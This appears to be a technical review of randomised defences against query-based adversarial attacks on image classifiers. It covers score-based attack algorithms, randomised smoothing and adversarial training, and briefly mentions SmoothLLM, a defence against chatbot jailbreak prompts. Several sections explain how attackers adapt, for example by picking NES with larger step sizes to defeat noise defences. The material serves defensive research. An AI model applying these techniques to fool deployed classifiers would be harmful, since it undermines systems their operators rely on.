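# Randomised defences that perturb each query once: accuracy, overhead and robustness to informed attackers

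## What does it mean to perturb each query once, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

A per-query randomised defence protects a machine-learning model from people who try to fool it by sending it inputs and studying the answers. For each input, the defender's software draws a new random perturbation, applies it somewhere in the computation, runs the model once and returns the result. Researchers have developed and tested these defences mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most of the evidence comes from two public image collections: CIFAR-10, with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in a thousand classes.

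### Adversarial examples and the margin

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions: the model assigns the altered image to the wrong class, the altered image lies within a fixed distance ε of the original, and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

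The distance ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the usual choice in this literature, lets the attacker shift every value by up to 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to others. Common ℓ2 budgets are 1 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 2.8, well over the usual budget of 1. Attacks under the ℓ2 budget also tend to need more queries.

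A classifier first computes one raw number per class, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. Each class's score is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over all classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the scores are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

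An attacker uses the scores to compute the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Here it is 0.73. The model is right while the margin is positive, and an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, succeeds once the margin drops below zero. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and compares that class's score with the highest score among the others.

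### Four attackers, by what they can see

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the exact gradient of the margin with respect to each pixel. The standard method repeatedly takes a small step along that gradient, then projects the image back inside the perturbation budget.

The other attackers work without the weights. *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of such black-box attacks, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark with 29 implemented query attacks, both divide these attacks into transfer, score-based and decision-based types. A transfer attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples for it, and sends the finished images to the target. A score-based attacker queries the target itself and uses changes in the scores to choose the next input. A decision-based attacker also queries the target but gets only the predicted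 label. These attacks usually start from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then shrink the alteration while keeping the wrong label.

Attackers need far fewer queries when they can see the classifier's scores. In early experiments for *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. With all the scores visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top class and its score, the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, it was 2.7 million, and success fell to 90%. Label-only attacks have improved a great deal since, but *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that they still need thousands of queries, while the best score-based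 attacks need dozens.

Per-query randomised defences are meant mainly to stop score-based attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), whose *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* gave the field its standard example, focused on score-based attacks and covered decision-based ones in a supplement. They left out transfer attacks on the ground that a good substitute model usually requires the target's own training data, which an outsider rarely has. That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but an attacker could still try a transfer attack.

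### Searching with the scores

A score-based attacker cannot compute the direction in which the margin falls fastest without the weights, but can change the image slightly, query again and see whether the margin moved. Nearly all score-based attacks use this comparison in one of two ways.

Gradient estimation turns the comparison into a slope. Write f(x) for the margin at image x, u for a random direction with one normally distributed number per pixel value, and μ for the size of the trial step. The estimate is

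g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

Suppose the margin is 0.730 at x and 0.728 at x + μu, with μ = 0.01. The difference, −0.002, divided by μ is −0.2, so g = −0.2u. The attacker wants the margin to fall and so moves against g, which here means along u, by a separately set step size. If the margin had risen, the attacker would have moved along −u instead. The attacker then clips any pixel value that falls outside the budget.

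A single random direction gives very little information about a gradient with thousands of components, so attackers average g over many directions before each step. The average converges to the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the margin, as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) derive in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Averaging takes many queries, so an attacker who is limited to 10,000 and uses 50 for each estimate gets 200 steps.

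NES, which Ilyas and colleagues adapted from natural evolution strategies, works this way. It queries opposite pairs of points, x + μu and x − μu, which makes the estimate less noisy for the same number of queries. *Prior Convictions* (2018) introduced Bandit, which saves queries by building each estimate on prior information. It uses the fact that the gradient at one step resembles the gradient at the step before, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The paper reported a two- to sixfold improvement over earlier methods in success rate and query efficiency.

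Random search dispenses with the slope. The attacker tries a change, computes

h = f(x + μu) − f(x)

and keeps the change if h is negative. Otherwise the image stays as it was and the attacker tries something else. How far the margin fell makes no difference to the decision, only whether it fell.

Square, the attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed, is the best-known case. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes that shift each colour value up or down by the full budget. At every iteration it picks a square patch at a random position, chooses up or down for each colour channel, and sets the patch to the corresponding edge of the budget. It then queries the model once and keeps the patch if the margin is lower than the best so far. If the best margin was 0.730, for example, it keeps a patch that gives 0.710 and discards one that gives 0.740. Because the attacker remembers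 the best margin, each trial needs one query rather than two.

The patches shrink as the attack proceeds. A first patch that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture is 7 pixels wide, and under the original schedule the width falls to 4 pixels after fifty iterations. Qin and colleagues use μ for the patch size in Square but for a change in brightness in NES, so the two values can't be compared directly.

SignHunter falls between the two methods. It looks only for the sign of each gradient component, that is, whether a pixel value should go up or down. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes a divide-and-conquer procedure that flips the signs of a whole block, keeps the flip if it helps, and then moves on to smaller blocks. Qin and colleagues classify SignHunter as a search method, while Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, list it under gradient estimation.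 Either way, it depends, like the other attacks, on small differences between successive scores, which the defender's noise is meant to corrupt.

### What these attacks do to an undefended model

Two measures describe how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that are misclassified within the perturbation budget and the query budget (the maximum number of queries per image). Some authors instead report the attack failure rate or the accuracy that remains under attack. The second measure is the mean number of queries, which authors normally calculate over successful attacks only.

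Dashtbani and colleagues attacked two undefended ResNets, a common type of network, using 1,000 images from each collection. They set an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and allowed at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: success / mean queries | ImageNet, ResNet-50: success / mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% / 347 | 99.34% / 1,406 |
| Bandit | 100% / 213 | 99.6% / 428 |
| SignHunter | 100% / 213 | 100% / 314 |
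| Square | 100% / 115 | 100% / 74 |

Square fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image, in about 115 queries on average. With a cap of only 1,000 queries, Javeri and colleagues measured 99.38% success and a mean of 112 queries. Ilyas and colleagues noted in 2018 that one commercial image-screening service charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a million-query attack would cost about $2,400, while 115 queries would be too few to incur the charge.

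Even without a defence, some networks resist attack better than others. Fu and colleagues ran the Square attack with 2,500 queries on ImageNet pictures that their models had all classified correctly at the start. Accuracy dropped to 1.6% on a WideResNet but only to 15.1% on MaxViT-T, a newer design. If a defence is tested on a single network, part of its score may therefore come from that network.

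The mean number of queries can also mislead, because it leaves out failed attacks and so can fall when a defence gets stronger. With Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence switched on at its widest setting, the mean for Bandit on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 213 queries to 4.4. The success rate had also fallen, from 100% to 1.56%, so the mean covered only the few images on which the attack succeeded almost at once.

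### One draw, one pass, one answer

Random Noise Defense (RND), which Qin and colleagues studied, is the simplest example of the pattern. When image x arrives, the defender draws v, one normally distributed number per pixel value, multiplies it by a noise size ν, runs the model once on x + νv, and returns the output. If the same image arrives again, the defender draws a new v, so the scores differ slightly. When an attacker compares f(x + μu) with f(x), each answer contains separate noise, so the difference may have the wrong sign. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the answers to repeated queries, but this requires more queries.

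The randomness need not go into the input. Dashtbani and colleagues sort the existing defences into four groups by where it enters:

- the input, as in RND;
- the features, meaning the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output;
- the weights;
- the output, where the defender adds noise to the logits or, in Random Logit Scaling, multiplies them all by one random positive number.

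Where a defence applies the perturbation affects whether it can change the predicted label. Noise in the input passes through the whole network and has a hard-to-predict effect on the scores, so it sometimes changes the label of a benign image. Noise in the features or weights carries the same risk. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order and therefore the label, but adding independent noise to each logit can change both.

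Qin and colleagues started from the fact that a defender cannot tell whether a query is honest or malicious, and does not know which attack is under way. Anything the defender does to an attacker's queries must therefore be done to everyone's. From this they drew three requirements for a good defence.

The defence should preserve clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the defended model classifies correctly. Authors usually report the drop from the undefended model's accuracy in percentage points.

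A defence that perturbs each query once should have low overhead, measured as the extra time per query compared with the bare model, plus any retraining. Drawing one random number per pixel value takes negligible time compared with running a deep network. Some rival defences are slower. Javeri and colleagues' defence, which uses no randomness, has to compute how the logits respond to each pixel, which lengthens each query by about 15%.

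The defence should also be plug-and-play, so that an operator can attach it to a model already in service. Fu and colleagues use that term only for modules that sit wholly before or after the model. Adding noise to the features or weights doesn't meet this stricter definition because the operator needs access to the network's internals, although it may still require no retraining.

All three requirements concern the burden the defence places on its owner. None specifies how much robustness it must provide, though Qin and colleagues do call for robustness "against all kinds of black-box attacks" in the slides for their conference talk. For RND, they wanted noise that rarely changes a prediction but disturbs the attacker's search as much as possible. Both effects grow with ν, so the defender cannot minimise changes to predictions while maximising disturbance to the search.

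## Why not vote over many noisy copies, or train a more robust model?

An operator with spare computing power could run the model on many noisy copies of each image and return the most common label. A few wrong answers would not change the result, so the operator could use much more noise. This method, called randomised smoothing, has a mathematical guarantee that RND lacks. The other established option is to train a model that resists small perturbations.

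### How the vote produces a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f. To classify an image x, the defender

1. makes n copies of x and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy;
2. runs f on all the copies and counts the labels;
3. returns the most common label, or abstains if its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance.

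The guarantee concerns the label that would win if n were infinite. When an attacker shifts the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

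Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B is an upper bound for every other label. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 2.05. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, R is 0.51. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.25 cuts the winning label's share from 98% to 85%, and one of length 0.51 cuts it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about f and holds even against an attacker who has the weights.

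Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to bound its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. They need so many because the number of copies limits the radius the defender can certify. Even if every copy gets the same label, their formula gives a maximum radius of about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a more general approximation of how the radius shrinks as the defender uses fewer copies.

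### The cost of a million queries

Returning a label takes far fewer copies than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for prediction, which took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. Certification took 110 seconds. Scaled up to a million queries, their figures give:

| Procedure | Passes per query | Passes per million queries | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy pass | 1 | 1 million | about 25 minutes |
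| Smoothed prediction | 100 | 100 million | about 42 hours |
| Smoothed prediction with certificate | 100,100 | 100.1 billion | about 3.5 years |

Newer hardware shortens the times but doesn't change the ratios. The second row is the fairer comparison for a live service, because computing a radius for each answer doesn't make the smoothed classifier more robust. A hundredfold increase is still a lot for a company whose main expense is running the model.

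With only 100 copies, the defender also abstains on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.25, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the defender abstain at a high rate by slightly altering images until two labels are nearly tied.

Robey and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2023 with SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. The defender makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes characters in each. The model then has to generate a response for every copy. A majority vote decides whether the attack has worked, and the user gets one of the responses that agree with the majority.

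### What a single draw gives up

Suppose that f labels 90% of an image's noisy copies correctly. A defence that draws once will be wrong on one query in ten, and two identical queries will disagree about whether the label is correct 18% of the time. A vote over 100 copies will almost never be wrong. But voting makes answers consistent without necessarily making them correct. If only 40% of the copies get the right label and the other 60% share a wrong one, the vote is nearly always wrong, while a single draw is right two times in five. (An operator can also get consistent answers by fixing the random seed, but the noise then becomes a fixed part of the model that an attacker can probe.)

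A single draw also gives up the robustness certificate that voting can provide, but with noise as small as RND's, that certificate would be weak. Qin and colleagues use ν = 0.02 on an ordinary model. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified ℓ2 radius would be only 0.08, far below the usual budgets of 1 and 5.

A useful certificate needs much more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 classified 67% of pictures correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1, compared with about 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) suggests that accuracy may fall because, at some noise levels, smoothing shrinks the range of decision rules that the classifier can represent.

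In return, the certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 49%, meaning that 49% of pictures were both correctly classified and certified to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This guarantee covers only small perturbations. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every value of a full-size ImageNet picture by 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 19.

The base model also needs retraining on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing correctly classified and certified 63.4% of images with noise training and 8.4% without. Smoothing makes no assumptions about f, but it is much harder to add to an existing model than that suggests.

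### Does voting help the attacker?

Qin and colleagues also object that taking a majority vote over noisy copies gives the attacker a more accurate gradient estimate. The arithmetic supports this if the operator returns averaged scores, because averaging n independent draws divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. A defender who averages 100 copies therefore cuts that standard deviation by nine-tenths, without the attacker having to send any extra queries.

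One of their experiments allows a rough test. They let an NES attacker average M answers at each point and raised the query budget from 10,000 to 10,000 × M, which to the attacker is equivalent to 10,000 queries against a defender who averages M copies. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that failed fell from 48.4% at M = 1 to 36.1% at M = 5 and 34.2% at M = 10. On ImageNet, it fell from 76.2% to 70.5% and then 69.1%. Averaging helped the attacker, but most of the gain came by M = 5, and most of the attacks that had failed without averaging still failed at M = 10.

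The objection applies less to smoothing as Cohen and colleagues define it. Their procedure either returns a label or abstains, so the attacker sees no scores and has to use the slower label-only methods. Better feedback doesn't help the attacker inside the certified radius, because there are no adversarial examples there.

Outside that radius, the certificate doesn't measure how hard an attack would be. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, ran black-box attacks on smoothed classifiers and found that the settings that certify well differ greatly from those that defeat attacks while preserving accuracy. An operator who mainly wants to stop query attacks may therefore choose the wrong settings by maximising certified accuracy.

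### Attempts to make smoothing cheaper

Several methods published in 2026 replace most of the noisy passes. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 noisy passes. On four image collections, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the full vote. On CIFAR-10, it was 70.26% with the surrogate and 70.88% with the full vote.

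The computation moves to the preparation stage, since the training data consist of vote counts for every training image. On CIFAR-10, the method requires less total computation than 10,000-copy voting after about 50,000 queries, which implies about 500 million passes during preparation. Averaged over a million queries, that is still about 500 passes per query.

The guarantee is also weaker. In the main results it may fail for up to 25% of inputs, and it assumes that inputs resemble those used for calibration, which may not be true of an attacker's altered images. It covers the smoothed classifier around each input rather than the surrogate. The surrogate is an ordinary deterministic network, so if the operator returns its scores, an attacker can compare them without noise.

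Lin and colleagues treat the network as approximately linear around the image, calculate how input noise would spread the logits, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. Their method uses neither noise training nor a surrogate. It cut certification time from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

Their reported accuracy is harder to accept. At σ = 0.5 they certify 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images on a network trained without noise, while running real noisy copies through such a network certified 8.4%. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, and the confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not approximation error. The 85.4% figure is very unlikely to describe how the network behaves under real noise of that size.

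Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, are more open about what they give up. Their method, ProxC, uses a few hundred unlabelled images to set a score threshold. For each query, the defender picks a label by voting over 50 noisy copies, runs one more noisy copy, and approves the label if its score exceeds the threshold. This takes 51 passes instead of 2,000. The method guarantees that, on average over many inputs, at most 5% will be approved with a label that an attacker has changed, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image.

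At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 48.53%, compared with 56.08% for full smoothing. The gap was wider at a radius of 0.5 (28.04% compared with 47.62%), so the saving is most attractive for small perturbations.

One variant, ProxC-A, closely resembles a per-query randomised defence because it uses a single noisy pass both to choose the label and to decide whether to approve it. This gives a one-pass defence a limited guarantee, if the operator can accept abstentions. However, the 5% limit applies to each draw, and an attacker who resends the same image gets a new draw.

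Other researchers have worked on reducing the accuracy loss. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give each pixel its own noise level, so that the noise does less damage where the classifier depends on fine detail. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii. In Lin and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5, this method raised the share of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified and certified from 63.4% to 83.3%, but certification still took 9.4 seconds. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) add a penalty during noise training to improve certified robustness. The penalty requires little computation, but this method also still uses voting.

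### Training a more robust model

Adversarial training does the extra work before deployment. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model, usually with the white-box gradient method, and trains it to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The finished model answers each query in one pass, without added noise. Cohen and colleagues called adversarial training the most successful empirical defence of its time, although it normally comes without a certificate.

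Two earlier defences combine special training with noise inside the network. Random Self-Ensemble adds large Gaussian noise to the input and to the features at each layer, during training and use, and averages several noisy passes through one network. Parametric Noise Injection combines adversarial training with noise in the input or the weights of each layer, and sets the amount of noise during training.

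Qin and colleagues compared these methods with RND on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, using attacks tuned to each defence:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES attacks that failed | Bandit attacks that failed | Square attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 5.0% | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 84.12% | 39.6% | 37.2% | 24.3% |
| Parametric Noise Injection | 87.20% | 72.5% | 82.4% | 61.2% |
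| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 80.7% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

RND kept the most accuracy but stopped only about one in nine Square attacks, while adversarial training stopped half of them. Random Self-Ensemble looks like a poor choice here, since it lost more accuracy than adversarial training and was less robust against all three attacks.

On ImageNet, the case for adversarial training is weaker. It reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 74.90% to 61.60%, while RND reduced it only to 73.00%. Adversarial training stopped far more NES attacks than RND (72.4% vs. 24.5%) but only slightly more Square attacks (15.9% vs. 10.1%), and it stopped fewer Bandit attacks (41.6% vs. 53.6%). An operator with the resources for adversarial training can use both defences, because adding fresh noise to each query also works on an adversarially trained model.

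## How does noise added to the input mislead an attacker who reads the scores?

Two groups published almost the same defence in 2021. Random Noise Defense (RND) runs the model on x + νv instead of the input x, where v is random noise and ν sets its size. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) uses the same method but calls it Small Noise Defense and writes σ instead of ν. Both take one extra line of code in front of the model. At ν = 0.02 the noise is faint, moving a typical pixel value by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

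Byun and colleagues explain the effect with a function of one variable. Suppose an attacker wants the slope near 1 and queries the points 1.000 and 1.001. The defender's noise happens to add 0.08 to the first and −0.03 to the second, so the attacker receives the function's values at 1.080 and 0.971. If the true slope is 1, the attacker should see a rise of 0.001 but sees a fall of 0.109. The attacker divides this change by the intended step of 0.001 and estimates a slope of −109.

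The same thing happens with images. Instead of the true change in the margin, f(x + μu) − f(x), the attacker receives

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

with two separate noise draws, v₁ and v₂. An attacker who estimates gradients divides this by the step size μ, which magnifies the error when μ is small. An attacker who uses random search needs only the sign, and the noise can reverse it.

### How often the sign comes out wrong

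The error rate can be calculated exactly if the margin is linear close to x, with gradient G, and the attacker's direction u is Gaussian. The true change in the margin is then μG·u, which has a standard deviation of μ‖G‖, where ‖G‖ is the length of the gradient. The two noise draws contribute νG·(v₁ − v₂), with a standard deviation of √2·ν‖G‖. Dividing the second standard deviation by the first cancels ‖G‖ and gives the ratio k = √2·ν/μ, which does not depend on how steep the margin is or how many pixels the image has.

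Now rescale both parts to standard normal variables, a for the true change and b for the noise. The attacker reads the sign of a + kb instead of the sign of a. Plotted as a point on a plane, (a, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the two signs disagree inside two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(k). The wedges' share of the full circle is the error rate:

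chance of a wrong sign = (1/π) · arctan(√2 · ν/μ)

Under the same assumptions, when an attacker estimates gradients for an image with thousands of pixel values, the noise multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 + 2(ν/μ)². The attacker must increase the number of directions averaged by the same factor to get an equally accurate gradient.

| ν/μ | Comparisons with the wrong sign | Directions needed, compared with no defence |
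|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4% | 1.02 times |
| 1 | about 30% | 3 times |
| 2 | about 39% | 9 times |
| 20 | about 49% | 801 times |

An attacker with a 50% error rate would be guessing. The error rate gets most of the way to 50% by ν = 2μ and then levels off. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) derives a similar arctangent for noise inside the network, where ν and μ are variances, and concludes that robustness saturates as the ratio grows. The error rate does saturate, but the attacker's workload keeps rising. As the ratio goes from 2 to 20, the error rate rises by only ten percentage points, while the number of directions grows almost ninetyfold.

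The errors in a 30% error rate also harm the attack less than if they were spread evenly across steps, because they fall mainly on steps that barely change the margin. Byun and colleagues ran each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images 100 times with noise of 0.01 and found that the margin's standard deviation averaged 0.04. The difference between two such margins has a standard deviation of about 0.057. If that difference is roughly normal, a step that lowers the margin by 0.002 will look like a rise 49% of the time, but one that lowers it by 0.1 will do so only 4% of the time.

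Real attacks can do better or worse than this simple case. NES compares opposite points, which doubles the distance between the two queries. This cuts the error rate from 30% to about 20% when ν = μ. Square is at a disadvantage because it never re-queries its best image so far, so one score that is low by chance can make it reject real improvements for a long time.

However, Square's patches are large changes. A patch 7 pixels wide covers 147 of a CIFAR-10 image's values. If half of them flip from one edge of the ℓ∞ budget to the other, the change is as long as a Gaussian step with μ of about 0.015. Noise of 0.02 would then reverse roughly a third of the comparisons. The fraction is probably lower in practice, because image networks tend to react more strongly to uniform patches than to random speckle.

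### What the theorems prove

Qin and colleagues analysed RND without assuming that the margin is linear. For their two theorems about attackers who do not average repeated answers, they assume only that the margin is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant L such that moving the image by a distance r changes the margin by at most L·r.

Their Theorem 1 covers gradient estimation. It concerns a smoothed margin, blurred by both the attacker's steps and the defender's noise. After Q steps, the average squared length of this margin's gradient is at most

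2 · L^(5/2) · B^(1/2) · d^(3/2) · (ν/μ + √2/2) / √((Q + 1) · τ)

Here d is the number of pixel values, B is the ℓ2 perturbation budget, and τ is the error the attacker will tolerate from the blurring that the trial steps cause. A gradient near zero means the attacker has reached a point where small steps no longer lower the smoothed margin, although the margin there may still be positive.

This expression depends on the defence only through the ratio ν/μ. Solving for Q shows that the number of queries the bound requires grows with (ν/μ + √2/2)². The bound requires about 6 times as many queries at ν = μ as it does without noise, and about 860 times as many at ν = 20μ. These factors are close to those in the table above when ν/μ is high and somewhat larger when it is low.

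The right-hand side in Theorem 1 shrinks towards zero as Q grows, whatever the ratio, so the noise can delay the attacker's search but cannot stop it from converging. Javeri and colleagues similarly criticise random defences in general, arguing that an attacker can recover a stable estimate by raising the query budget or averaging over the randomness.

Theorem 3 covers random search. If h is the true change in the margin, the chance that the noise reverses its sign is at most

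2 · L · ν · √d / |h|

Qin and colleagues then approximate |h| as L·μ·‖u‖, the largest change the step could cause, and conclude that the chance of an error rises with ν/μ. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a step along it causes a much smaller change. Even with the largest possible change, the bound for a Gaussian step is about 2ν/μ, since ‖u‖ is close to √d. The bound therefore exceeds 100%, and is uninformative, once the noise is more than half the size of the attacker's step, which includes the ratios above 1 at which RND is supposed to work.

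Fu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both results. A defender needs to know the minimum number of errors the attacker will make, or the minimum number of queries the attack will need. The theorems give only upper limits on the error and on the time the attack takes to converge, so even a defence with no effect would satisfy them.

The objection is correct, and the 2021 proofs don't resolve it, because Theorem 3 is derived from Markov's inequality, which gives only an upper bound on a probability. The arctangent formula gives the error rate itself, but it holds only for a linear margin and Gaussian steps. The evidence that ν/μ matters for real networks therefore comes from experiments.

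### What the 2021 experiments found

Qin and colleagues tested seven score-based attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used untargeted attacks with at most 10,000 queries per image and, in the main experiments, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. They varied the noise and the attacker's step separately and averaged the results over three random seeds. The figures below, from *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), are the shares of attacks that failed against VGG-16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10. Without noise, neither attack failed at any of these step sizes.

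| Attack step μ | Defence noise ν | ν/μ | NES attacks that failed | Bandit attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 48.4% | 69.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 43.7% | 67.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 6.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0% | 58.0% |

Both columns fall as the ratio falls, as the theory predicts. With ν = μ = 0.01, NES succeeded on essentially every image, and the mean number of queries rose only from 267 to 399. Qin and colleagues concluded that small noise doesn't guarantee protection, and that earlier work, including Byun and colleagues', had overestimated the protection by ignoring the attacker's step size.

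The ratio doesn't explain the difference between the two attacks, though. At ν = μ, where NES never failed, Bandit failed more than half the time. A likely reason is that NES spent 30 queries on each gradient estimate before moving, so many of the errors cancelled out. Bandit moves after only a couple of queries and builds each estimate on the last, so errors carry over.

Failure rates on ImageNet can mislead unless they are compared with those of the undefended model. With steps of 0.0001, Bandit failed on 59.8% of pictures without noise and 71.1% with noise of 0.01, so most of the apparent protection came from a poor choice of step. At a step of 0.01, the same noise had a real effect on Bandit, raising its failures from 5.0% to 58.6%. For NES at that step, failures rose from 5.0% to 17.9%.

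Byun and colleagues ran score-based attacks on 250 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries. One of their attacks was SimBA, which picks one direction at a time from a fixed set, adds it to or subtracts it from the image, and keeps the change if it lowers the true class's score. SimBA-DCT uses smooth, wave-like patterns as the directions.

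| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, noise 0.001 | Success, noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

These reductions are large, but they were measured against unmodified attacks. The Bandit row also shows the opposite of the expected trend, with twice as many attacks succeeding at ten times the noise. Byun and colleagues don't explain this. The larger noise may sometimes change the label by itself, which is then counted as a successful attack.

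A fairer test lets the attacker adjust to the defence. For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and also let the attacker average up to ten answers per point, a tactic that a later section examines. They kept whichever settings made each attack strongest. With ν = 0.02 on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the results varied enormously from one attack to another:

| Attack | No defence: failed / mean queries | RND: failed / mean queries |
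|---|---|---|
| NES | 1% / 466 | 5.0% / 843 |
| Square | 2% / 137 | 11.6% / 762 |
| ZO-signSGD | 6% / 582 | 14.3% / 942 |
| SignHunter | 3% / 168 | 22.6% / 977 |
| Bandit | 3% / 210 | 47.8% / 273 |
| SimBA (ℓ2 budget) | 4% / 457 | 54.9% / 2,113 |
| ECO | 0% / 458 | 68.8% / 913 |

ZO-signSGD closely resembles NES, and ECO searches for the best set of pixel blocks to shift up or down. Some of the spread between the attacks may reflect how much of each could be tuned. SignHunter and ECO follow fixed schedules of step sizes, so an attacker can't choose a larger step without redesigning the attack.

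An average over the seven rows would overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker chooses the attack. Someone who knows about RND would pick NES and succeed on 95% of images with fewer than 850 queries each. RND roughly doubled the number of queries that attack needed. It did much better against ECO, but an informed attacker has no reason to use ECO.

### Why a larger step helps the attacker, and where it stops helping

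The defender sets the noise size ν, and the attacker sets the trial step size μ. An attacker who suspects RND can lower the ratio ν/μ by taking larger trial steps, without sending extra queries. On VGG-16 with ν = 0.02, raising μ from 0.001 to 0.01 cut NES's failure rate from 48.4% to 6.0%. On ImageNet with Inception v3, the same change cut it from 76.2% to 31.3%.

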